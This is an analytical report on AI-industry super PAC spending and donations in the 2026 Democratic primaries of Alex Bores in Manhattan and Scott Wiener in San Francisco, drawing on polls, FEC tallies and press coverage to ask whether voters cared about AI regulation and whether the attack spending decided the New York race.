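Larsen gave You Can Push Back all but $1,500 of the money it had received by the end of May. The filing lists him as chief executive of Ripple, one of the companies that funded Fairshake, and Wimbish describes him as an investor in Anthropic. A crypto executive was therefore paying to defeat a method copied from his own industry. The committee also spent more than $1 million on consultants and other operating costs, including $350,000 for a field programme. Tallies of independent expenditures don't include that money.

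Guardrails Alliance started only days before the primary. Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and the Working Families Party. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026) put its available money at about $5 million, but Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* found nearly $400,000 in the super PAC's account at the end of June. Pledges, or money held by its linked nonprofit, could explain the difference.

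Green kept his distance from Anthropic, the largest of Bores's other backers. He told Wimbish that Anthropic had more money but did not have "clean hands" when it came to warning voters about big AI companies. Anyone who thinks an attack by AI investors proves a candidate's independence should be uncomfortable when other AI investors pay for his defence.

### What Anthropic gave, and what it could pay for

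Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It barred the group from using either gift to influence an election.

The February announcement did not say so. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to support public education about AI and promote safeguards, and complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". Readers could easily take this as a promise to fund the other side of the election fight, and many journalists did. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described a political action committee "backed by Anthropic" spending $450,000 to support Bores.

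In April, Transformer revealed the restriction in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* and acknowledged that it had made the same mistake. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions, so the company may have had a legal reason for it as well as any preference of its own.

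The correction did not spread far. In June, Fortune ran an Associated Press article by Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, under a headline that continued "Anthropic spent $10 million to rescue him". Leading the Future made the same charge in a statement quoted by Newsday, which said Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" would spend millions to send Bores to Congress.

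Anthropic's employees gave about $3.15 million of the $4.91 million that the Public First super PAC raised. Citation Needed calls the super PAC "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, but the employees gave in their own names, and the company does not appear among the donors.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the July gift, it said the group could not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. This went further than its April statement, which mentioned only federal elections. The July money also arrived four weeks after Bores lost.

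Restricted gifts can still help a group spend more on elections. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of its own money on public education, Anthropic's gift could pay for that work and free the $20 million for super PACs. If the group would have done no such work without Anthropic, the gift freed no money for elections.

Tax law adds another way for this to happen, because lawyers have typically read it as letting a 501(c)(4) put just under half of its spending into elections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nonprofit has $30 million from donors who don't mind how it is used. It can spend just under $15 million on elections. If a company then gives $20 million for education alone, the budget grows to $50 million and the nonprofit can spend nearly $25 million on elections, all of it from the original donors. The company's gift has let election spending rise by almost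 $10 million without funding any of it directly.

It is unclear how much this mattered in practice. The group's spokesperson would not tell Transformer what share of its contributions could go to elections. Education is also hard to separate from campaigning. Public First Action ran an ad saying New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. The ad did not tell anyone how to vote, so it may not count as political activity under tax rules.

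So it is wrong to say that Anthropic spent $10 million on Bores, though it would be naive to say that its gifts had no bearing on elections. The mistaken reports may have helped Public First. Transformer argued that apparent backing from a rich AI company made the network look like a credible counterweight, which could attract other donors and embolden politicians. In April, when the network's super PACs had spent only $3.48 million, Transformer compared it to a paper tiger. By June, the network had spent many times that amount on a single primary.

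### Employees who gave to the bill authors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First in May 2026. Many Anthropic employees gave directly to candidates. Transformer counted $263,000 from them to Bores and $202,199 to Wiener. They gave another $191,863 to Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had also written an AI bill.

Donors at OpenAI were divided. Mission Local, which analysed filings up to June 2026, found that 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000 and 17 gave Wiener $93,000, although their company had publicly opposed SB 1047. Including their gifts to Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance, the employees gave about $584,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

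OpenAI says its employees speak for themselves when they donate. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that these workers have skills that are hard to replace, which makes it easier for them to oppose their employer's leaders. Li also pointed out that the donors are a subset with strong political opinions. The views of seventeen donors don't show what most of OpenAI's staff thought about Wiener or his bill.

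### Donors and voters

These records are good evidence that writing a bill is a credential with donors. Transformer's list of the main recipients of Anthropic employees' money includes the bill authors Bores, Wiener and Rutinel, but not Lasher, the RAISE Act's co-sponsor. Wiener received almost as much from these employees as Bores did, though he faced no public pledge to defeat him, so the employees seem to have given more because of the bills than because of the attack on Bores.

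Other explanations are possible. A tracker built around AI politics may miss gifts to candidates outside that fight. Bores had also worked in technology and probably had more friends at AI companies than Lasher, but that kind of background would explain Wiener's support less well, because he was a lawyer and career politician when these employees began to support him.

The super PAC money for Bores seems to have depended much more on the industry's attack on him. Bloomberg Government reported that the Public First network began spending for Bores after the industry's super PAC had spent $1.1 million against him. According to Transformer's early-June figures, Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3 million supporting Bores, a fifth of its eventual total. Cohen, who gave Public First $500,000, said Leading the Future had "motivated me in particular". Future bill authors might not receive $15 million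 in support if nobody attacked them.

None of this shows that voters value a candidate for writing a safety bill. The direct gifts came from a few dozen people who knew far more about AI than most voters do. A researcher in San Francisco can give Bores $3,500 for his primary but can't vote in it. Donors' money can buy advertisements that win votes, but it can also give rivals something to attack. Fortune reported that Lasher, on the night he won, promised not to take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the seat.

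Public First's record in other races doesn't settle the question either. By early July it had backed candidates in 11 races, and CNBC found that all of them except Bores had won. Bores was also the candidate it had spent the most on. These results don't show how much the group's support helped and how much its candidates benefited from advantages they already had.

By November, AI seemed to matter to many voters. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But more people named government corruption or the cost of living, and someone angry about a nearby data centre may never have heard of a frontier AI bill. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who donated to Wiener, told Mission Local that most people are "reasonably preoccupied with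 putting food on the table and making car payments".

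## The doubters: AI ranked low with voters, and AI money drew suspicion

The donors on both sides assumed that a frontier AI bill would matter to voters, or that they could make it matter. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress doubted this because he thought few people based their vote on AI. Some critics on the left worried instead that a bill author who accepted help from one part of the AI industry would look bought, whatever the bill required.

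### Few people vote on AI

Three days after Bores lost, Rogelberg quoted Kovacevich as saying he was not convinced "that AI is a top priority for voters". In a March NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But Kovacevich was talking about how much the issue affects voters' choices, and people can dislike AI without basing their vote for Congress on it.

The best-known evidence on his side comes from *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by Blue Rose Research, the firm of Democratic pollster David Shor. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Rogelberg gives the sample as more than 6,000 people. Blue Rose's slides list samples of about that size for other questions but none for the ranking, so the number may belong to a different part of the research.

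In March 2026 Blue Rose Research ranked AI 30th of 40 issues. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) describes the ranking as a "maxdiff experiment", in which people see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important. This method orders a long list well, but it doesn't show how many people would change their vote over a low-ranked issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* pointed out that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion. Most campaign managers would still expect those issues to be able to hurt a candidate.

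*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses Blue Rose's research as a Democratic messaging document because the research ends by testing which AI rhetoric wins support for Democrats. That is a good reason to be careful with Blue Rose's questions about inequality and the rich. AI's ranking of 29th is less suspect, since a firm that wanted to sell Democrats on AI as an issue had no obvious motive to place it that low.

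A popular position can win very few votes if few people vote on that issue. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, 700 want stricter AI rules and 300 don't, a 40-point lead. Only 30 of the voters choose a candidate based on AI policy, and they split in the same proportion, 21 to 9. A candidate who promises stricter rules would win this group by 12 votes against an opponent who rejects them, so the issue would add only 1.2 points to her margin across the district.

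Now suppose her opponent co-sponsored her bill. The 21 people who want stricter rules could be happy with either of them. If 11 vote for her because she wrote the bill and the other 10 split evenly, she gets 16 votes. If the 9 who dislike the bill all choose the co-sponsor as the milder option, he gets 14. Writing the bill then puts her ahead by two votes in a thousand. If AI decided 200 of the thousand votes instead of 30, the same split would put her ahead by 13, which could settle a very close primary.

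Manhattan Democrats had roughly this choice between Bores and Lasher. San Francisco's voters didn't have a clear opponent of AI regulation among the leading candidates either. Mission Local (2026) found that Wiener, Chakrabarti and Chan all supported regulation, though Chan doubted that AI would be as transformative as many people hoped or feared.

### Concern rose, but mostly about data centres and jobs

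*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September 2026, up from 7% in December 2025. AI still ranked far behind the cost of living, at 60%, and jobs, at 44%.

The evidence from around election day on how much AI mattered to voters at first seems contradictory. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which only 3% of voters called AI data centres the country's most important issue. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said after the vote that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in its exit polls.

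Question wording explains much of the difference. People asked to pick one issue tend to pick prices, while people asked about data centres can call them a major factor without ranking them above anything else. Neither answer shows whether someone would have voted differently if the candidates had swapped positions on AI, which is what a bill author needs to know.

Local ballot measures avoid this problem because they concern only data centres, and by Mills's count the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. Candidates had a harder time using the issue. Reason noted that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, and suggested that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so voters saw little difference between the parties. But the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard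 lines on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

Much of this anger had little to do with the bills Bores and Wiener had written. In Boudreau's survey, people's main worries about data centres were higher utility bills and scarce water, and a law on catastrophic risk doesn't address either. People can also oppose data centres without wanting to slow AI down. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. But the same group opposed a data centre within ten miles of home by 40% to 29%.

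Many voters also worried about jobs, which the bills didn't address. Blue Rose found that 79% of people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI. The firm also warned that too many conversations about AI dealt with "policy specifics, timelines, regulation" and, in its view, missed what mattered to voters.

Many voters also worried about an AI catastrophe, but few of them ranked AI as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that finished three weeks before the New York primary. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two. That is a very small base for a candidate running on preventing catastrophe, although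 people can support a frontier AI bill without expecting extinction, and Manhattan Democrats who had seen months of AI advertising may have cared more than voters nationally.

Both bill authors also took the less popular side on data centres. Wiener opposed a moratorium on building them, while Chan and Chakrabarti supported one, Mission Local reported. Lasher also favoured a moratorium, and Bores did not. Voters whose main complaint about AI was data centres therefore had a reason to vote against the man who had written the AI law. This may not have lost either candidate many votes in dense cities, where few people expect a data centre next door, but it shows that a general backlash against AI may not turn into support for a candidate who wrote a bill to regulate it.

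Bores's best answer was to run on more than the bill. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) reports that he also proposed taxing companies' use of AI and protecting children. A parent worried about a chatbot might then see the RAISE Act as proof that he could get a law passed, even if they didn't care about biological weapons. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, described a mood that could help such a candidate. At the Newsweek panel Mills covered, he said voters felt that the world was slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

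Opinion could also change quickly. Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. A serious AI accident might similarly make voters care more about frontier safety, but Bores and Wiener had to appeal to voters with the opinions they held in 2026.

### The charge that AI companies had captured the authors

The left was suspicious of pro-safety money before either bill author faced a primary. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported on the March primary in North Carolina's 4th District, where Jobs and Democracy PAC was spending nearly $700,000 to support Representative Valerie Foushee. She was one of three co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, and the PAC's network was also running advertisements for another co-chair. Dayen saw at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest,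 because an AI company had helped fund the network supporting people who would develop the party's AI policy.

Foushee's challenger, Nida Allam, connected the money to a proposed data centre in the district, and hundreds of residents asked the candidates to reject AI super PAC support. Foushee must have won, since CNBC later counted Bores as the only loser among the candidates the network had backed by early July. But she was an incumbent, so her win doesn't show that the money was harmless.

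In San Francisco, Chakrabarti made a more serious charge, that super PAC support was Wiener's reward for weakening SB 53. New India Abroad also quotes him calling the arrangement a "win-win" because Wiener could say he was regulating AI, which he knew was popular, while the companies carried on much as before.

California gave up a great deal between SB 1047 and SB 53, but in stages and under pressure from different people.

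| What California gave up | When | Who wanted it gone |
|---|---|---|
| The bar on releasing risky models, the shutdown requirement and mandatory safety testing | After the September 2024 veto | Newsom and most AI companies opposed SB 1047 |
| Independent audits from 2030 | 2025 negotiations | Opponents of SB 53, though it is unclear which |
| A maximum fine of $10 million, cut to $1 million | 2025 negotiations | Opponents of SB 53, though it is unclear which |
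| Whistleblower protection for contractors and most employees | Final amendments, September 2025 | AI companies, by one account |
| Customer checks by operators of computing clusters | September 2–5, 2025 | Unclear |

The largest losses came with the veto of SB 1047. Silicon Valley had campaigned fiercely against the bill, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. OpenAI opposed it publicly, and Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the company's letter did not criticise a single provision. Unlike most of the industry, Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version, Rogelberg reports.

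Wiener built SB 53 around the report of Newsom's working group. Edwards (2025) pointed out in *California's newly signed AI law* that the bill left out safety testing. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Wiener thanking the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". Newsom therefore had a direct part in the compromise, and Wiener needed his signature.

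The last-minute changes fit Chakrabarti's account better. San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts could have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer who reported a danger. The final version covered only employees whose jobs involved assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The outlet says the narrower coverage gave companies what they wanted, a lower risk of bad publicity and leaked trade secrets. In the same few days, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the bill dropped the requirement that computing-cluster operators collect customer information.

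So Chakrabarti was right that Wiener's law became weaker and that AI companies benefited. The claim that Wiener was rewarded for this is much harder to support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but it had leaned towards the tougher SB 1047, so its goodwill didn't depend on Wiener producing a weak law. Gazetteer SF puts the Public First network's support for Wiener at $500,000. The same network spent about $15 million on Bores, whose bill as passed had barred the release of risky models. The comparison is imperfect because Bores was under attack and Wiener wasn't, but it doesn't suggest that the network paid more for weaker laws.

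Chakrabarti had also spoken more favorably of SB 53 before the super PAC got involved. In Politico's *Benioff backtracked. Is San Francisco ready to forget?* (2025), he said it was "better to get something out there than nothing" and called for federal and international rules. By April 2026, his opponent's funding had changed and he was calling the law "practically meaningless", though its text was the same.

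A milder version of his complaint is more convincing. Anthropic could accept SB 53, and donors who want AI rules may prefer a legislator who negotiates with companies over one like Chakrabarti, who proposed a federal agency that would license model training. That preference can influence which candidates get help even without a bargain.

Wiener answered the charge at a forum on May 6, after Chakrabarti said he wasn't taking AI lobby money and the moderator asked Wiener to respond. Gazetteer SF's *Tepid rivalry* (2026) describes Wiener's annoyance at the "forced rebuttal". Gila's (2026) notes on the event record his reply that his legislation had passed over big tech's objections. This was true of SB 1047, which most AI companies opposed and Newsom later vetoed. It was only partly true of SB 53, which became law, because Anthropic endorsed it and the main opposition came from trade associations.

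His plans for Congress are better evidence that he hadn't switched sides. Mission Local reports that he wanted large fines, outside checks on whether developers met minimum safety standards, and court orders to stop a model's development if a company simply paid the fines. Campaign promises are easy to make, but these would restore much of what he had given up in Sacramento, and most AI companies had resisted outside checks.

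### The same attack in Manhattan

Bores's opponents used the money against him in a televised debate on June 4. The first question was about protecting jobs from AI, and in his answer, Lasher called himself the candidate "not backed by any of the big AI companies". Schlossberg asked whether regulators were disinterested or "in the pocket of the AI industry", according to City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026). Lasher also brought up the crypto money behind Bores and the "A" rating Bores had from a pro-crypto group.

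Some details of the criticism were wrong. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* that Lasher said Anthropic was spending $1 million to elect Bores. Anthropic had barred its gifts from election use, and Lasher may have meant the $1 million that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First. Lasher's figure of $3.5 million from a crypto billionaire matches Chris Larsen's donations. Schlossberg called Bores's proposed regulation "a dream come true" for tech companies, which is hard to believe because some of the industry's richest investors were paying to defeat Bores over it.

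Those investors made the same accusation against Bores. During a commercial break, Think Big ran an ad claiming that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Leading the Future's donors were paying to tell Democrats that a critic of the AI industry belonged to big business. The ad could persuade voters who disliked corporate money even if they had no interest in AI policy.

Bores called his opponents' attacks "Trump disinformation" and said OpenAI would be thrilled if any of them won. Calling the attacks disinformation was a poor reply, since the donors were real and voters could reasonably ask about them. He gave NOTUS a better answer, saying that his record was clear and that he had passed the country's strongest AI safety law. The claim about the law was defensible because, even after Hochul's amendments, New York had a shorter reporting deadline than California and higher fines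 for repeat violations. But the gap between the two states was much smaller than when the Assembly passed his bill.

Jobs and Democracy PAC defended itself in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, saying that candidates who championed AI guardrails "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech". This explains why Bores might need the help, but a voter who distrusted every AI company could accept that and still dislike where the money came from.

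### What the races could show

If Kovacevich was right that AI ranked low with voters, the two bill authors should have done about as well as similar candidates who hadn't written a bill. Endorsements, local reputation and name recognition should explain most of their support, and few of their voters should give AI as the reason for their choice. AI money could still help by making a candidate better known, but ads about rent or Trump should have worked about as well as ads about the bill.

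If the critics on the left were right, the bill authors should have lost support as voters learned who was paying for their campaigns. Bores should have lost more than Wiener, because he had far more AI-linked backing and his rivals attacked it on television. Chakrabarti should have gained from refusing such money, especially among voters who already distrusted big companies. If voters knew about the donors and backed the bill authors anyway, that would count against the critics' view.

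A narrow defeat for Bores would not by itself show that voters support AI regulation. Before the primary, Brad Carson told NOTUS that a very close loss would prove there was political support for it, though he also warned against reading too much into the result. Bores could finish a close second because voters liked his bill, because $15 million of advertising made him famous, or because he lost a lead when his rivals attacked his donors. Polls taken before and after the advertising began would help distinguish these explanations.

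## Did the campaign against Bores cost him the New York primary?

Alex Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 4,303 votes out of 107,890. In a race that close, the roughly $8 million Leading the Future spent against Bores could have decided the result. But the attack also brought him publicity and more than twice as much money in support, and Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI.

### The attack was about Palantir

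Jerrold Nadler announced in early September 2025 that he would retire, and the race for his seat drew so many candidates that several dropped out before the primary. Two of them, the City Council member Erik Bottcher and the nonprofit executive Liam Elkind, later endorsed Lasher. Bores, an Assembly member, was one of many candidates when Leading the Future pledged in November to keep him out of Congress.

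Think Big's advertising started small, with nearly $120,000 spent on its first attack ad in December and $326,000 on a second in January, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). The second ad claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir by building and selling technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and "powering their deportations". Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* quotes a Think Big narrator saying that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" and that Manhattan was smarter than that.

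The attack ads that journalists quoted were about Palantir, immigration and corporate money, and left out the RAISE Act, Leading the Future's stated reason for opposing Bores. That was probably sensible, because many Manhattan Democrats would have liked hearing that Bores had stood up to the AI industry. ICE was a much better subject for an attack that winter. Federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher went there to protest on the same weekend that Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter about the ad.

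Bores said he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract that he did work on. His campaign said a 2018 patent with his name on it covered software for reading big banks' loan records. City & State had found that his time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract and that the controversy over the contract began well before he left. Voters could fairly ask why he had stayed, but the ad said he had built technology for ICE. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future offered no evidence of that in his reply to the letter, and demanded that Bores disclose all his work at Palantir and how much the company had paid him.

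The attack also exposed Leading the Future to a charge of hypocrisy, because the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of its backers. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. Supporters of Bores sometimes overstated the connection. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the group a PAC sponsored by Palantir, but a donation from one co-founder doesn't make the company a sponsor.

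Attacks over Palantir were common in New York that year. City & State (2026) reported that in the neighbouring 10th District, a different super PAC ran social media ads against Brad Lander, the former city comptroller, over the city's investments in the company. An ad linking a Democrat to Palantir could therefore look like ordinary primary politics, and voters had no particular reason to suspect that AI investors had paid for it.

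### Money for Bores, endorsements for Lasher

Bores used the threat to raise money and get attention. In November he thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in raising the issue of AI regulation. His campaign later described the attacks as "one of the most politically inept advertising campaigns in recent memory". The forum post repeated that line to potential donors.

By June 3, Bores had raised $3.65 million, about $1 million more than Lasher. Transformer counted 122 contributions to Bores from employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta by early June, worth about $357,000, or a tenth of his total. Schlossberg and Conway had raised more, $3.92 million and $6.65 million, but finished far behind him.

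Lasher's main advantage was support from people the district's Democrats already knew. According to Ballotpedia, he had worked for Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and Nadler endorsed him on February 9, 2026. Hochul and Bloomberg also endorsed him. Several large unions, including the city's main teachers' union, backed Bores, as did Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the East Side in Congress until she lost to Nadler in 2022. Nancy Pelosi, who opposed Scott Wiener in San Francisco, endorsed Schlossberg.

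Bloomberg also backed a super PAC that spent $10 million promoting Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. That was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores, and it paid for positive advertising for a candidate who already had the support of most of the party's leaders. Bloomberg, a former employer of Lasher, may have been the most important spender in the race, although much of the coverage described it as a fight between AI companies.

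Judging by spending, Bores faced mostly hostile advertising all winter, then far more friendly than hostile advertising in the last three weeks. In early March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported $1.95 million in spending against him by Leading the Future's network and only $602,208 in his favour. By early June, AI-linked groups had spent $5.50 million for him and $4.17 million against him. About two weeks later, Brown and colleagues put the spending against him at $7.6 million and the support at more than $10 million, with another $3.5 million pledged by Chris Larsen. The supporters' total had reached about $18 million by primary night.

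Some of this money paid for ads about the attack itself. Fortune reported that three of the five ads in one commercial break during the June 4 debate were about Bores. The first was from Think Big. In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC that Trump's megadonors had designed to destroy Bores. The third presented him as a champion of the working class. A viewer could tell from these ads that rich people were fighting over Bores, but not what the RAISE Act required.

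His rivals used this to dismiss the whole argument. The candidates debated again on June 9, and in one of the two debates Schlossberg told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" and was not standing up to Trump's donors. Bores replied that the dispute was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who didn't. That reasonably described the donors' disagreement, but not his own with Lasher, who had co-sponsored his bill.

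Lasher won with 38.9% of the vote to Bores's 34.9%. Schlossberg took 10.9%, public health expert Nina Schwalbe 7.2%, and Conway 6.1%. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected, but he also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, part of which Bores represented in the Assembly. Bores did best in neighbourhoods with younger residents, such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

### What the spending totals count

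Published spending totals for the race range from $8 million to $27 million, mostly because they include different groups. On election night, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* cited a Politico tally of about $8 million against Bores and $18 million for him. Rogelberg gives the same figure against him and $19 million for him. Sledge's October analysis of FEC records gives $21.3 million for the two main AI networks. West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"* (2026) cites an estimate of $27 million for all super PACs with backers in AI and technology.

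| Total | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About $8 million | Leading the Future's network, against Bores | Everyone else |
| About $13 million | Public First's network, for Bores, on NOTUS's election-night count | Larsen's super PAC and the smaller groups |
| $18–19 million | All the AI-linked and crypto-funded groups that supported Bores | Bores's own campaign |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future's and Public First's networks, for and against Bores | Larsen's super PAC, the smaller groups and Bloomberg |
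| $26–27 million | The $8 million against Bores plus the $18–19 million for him | Bloomberg and the candidates' own campaigns |
| About $10 million | The Bloomberg-backed super PAC, for Lasher | Everyone else |
| $12.5 million | All eight candidates' own campaign spending up to June 3 | The last three weeks, and all outside groups |

The $18 million figure is well supported. Jobs and Democracy PAC's $15.03 million, You Can Push Back's $1.9 million, Dream NYC's $582,000 and Guardrails Alliance's nearly $300,000 add up to $17.8 million, and the figures for You Can Push Back and Dream NYC don't include the final weeks. Sledge's total is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Jobs and Democracy PAC's $15.03 million and the $8.2 million that Hashim and Irwin counted against Bores come to $23.2 million, almost $2 million more than Sledge found. Late or amended reports might explain the gap.

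The $26 million excludes spending by Bloomberg and the candidates, so it understates the cost of all the advertising in the race. Adding them brings total spending to about $49 million, but that includes staff and other costs besides advertising.

With Bloomberg's spending included, outside groups spent about $18 million to help Bores and about as much to hurt him or help Lasher ($8 million against Bores and $10 million for Lasher). AI-linked groups alone spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, so counting only their money makes it look as if he lost despite a large spending advantage.

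### The polls disagreed about where Bores started

In March each AI super PAC network had a poll suggesting that its advertisements were working, and Transformer published both. Public First Action's poll put Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher, and Brad Carson said that nearly $2 million in attacks had left Bores leading the primary. Leading the Future's poll put Bores at 11%, well behind Schlossberg.

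Carson's figures match Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), a survey of 608 likely voters. Schoen Cooperman's rival poll, reported in West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026), covered 300 voters in the same week. If both had been simple random samples of the same voters, chance would produce a nine-point gap in Bores's support less than once in a thousand tries. The pollsters must have reached different kinds of people or asked them different questions.

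The two polls asked different questions. Schoen Cooperman's list included several candidates who later dropped out, and 11% of respondents chose someone outside the top four. Public Policy Polling named only the four main candidates. Just before that, it had asked voters for their opinion of each one, starting with Bores, which might have helped him because voters barely knew his name. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), a poll for Conway's campaign, gives Leading the Future's result some outside support, since it also put Bores at 11%. But Conway had his own reasons to publish a poll that showed him in second place.

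Later polls were closer to Carson's number. *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (Hart Research Associates, 2026), which names no sponsor, had Bores at 19% in mid-March. *Polling Results* (Honan, 2026) reported the same figure in April, from a poll for a group that wanted to rebuild Penn Station and had no obvious interest in AI. In May, an Emerson College Polling survey for the television station PIX11 had Lasher at 22% and Bores at 20%. A later poll for AARP, which represents older Americans, gave Lasher an 11-point lead among voters aged 50 and over.

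| Dates in 2026 | Pollster and known sponsor | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| Feb 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman, for Leading the Future | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Feb 25–Mar 2 | GQR, for Conway | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Feb 26–27 | Public Policy Polling, for Public First Action | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
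| Mar 9–13 | Hart Research Associates | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| Apr 16–22 | Honan, for Grand Penn Community Alliance | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| May 6–9 | Hart | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | 20%, with other candidates |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College Polling, for PIX11 | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
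| May 27–Jun 1 | Siena, for AARP, ages 50 and over | 416 | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| June 23 | Result | 107,890 votes | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% | |

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. The earliest of these polls had him at 9%, but it began more than two months after the pledge, when Think Big had already run two attack ads, so it doesn't show where he stood beforehand. Calvin may have seen private polling, and it's quite believable that few voters had heard of Bores in the autumn.

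Even if Calvin is right, Lasher had just as little support at first. The same pollster had him at 8% in early February and 6% later that month, and he finished with 39%. Leading the Future never attacked him, so a candidate could rise from single digits without a backlash. Lasher and Bores both gained as undecided voters made up their minds and Schlossberg and Conway lost support.

From mid-March on, every poll but one put Bores between 19% and 21%. Spending against him more than doubled between early March and early June, and spending for him grew about ninefold, with no obvious effect on his share. The advertising may have done very little, or the two sides may have cancelled each other out. The polls were also too small to show whether the spending had an effect. Emerson's had a margin of error of 4.8 points, so it could easily have missed a shift as large as Lasher's final lead.

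### What voters had heard about him

The attacks reached voters. In Public Policy Polling's late February survey, 55% of voters had seen, heard or read "a lot" or "some" about Bores. Asked what kind of things these were, 56% said mostly negative and 9% said mostly positive. But two weeks later, Hart found that 20% of voters recalled mostly negative information from the past few weeks, 14% recalled mostly positive information, and more than half recalled nothing.

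Some of the bad news about Bores came from sources other than Think Big. On February 13, Bloomberg Government reported that he had faced a claim about sexual comments at Palantir. The polls don't separate the effect of news coverage from that of advertising.

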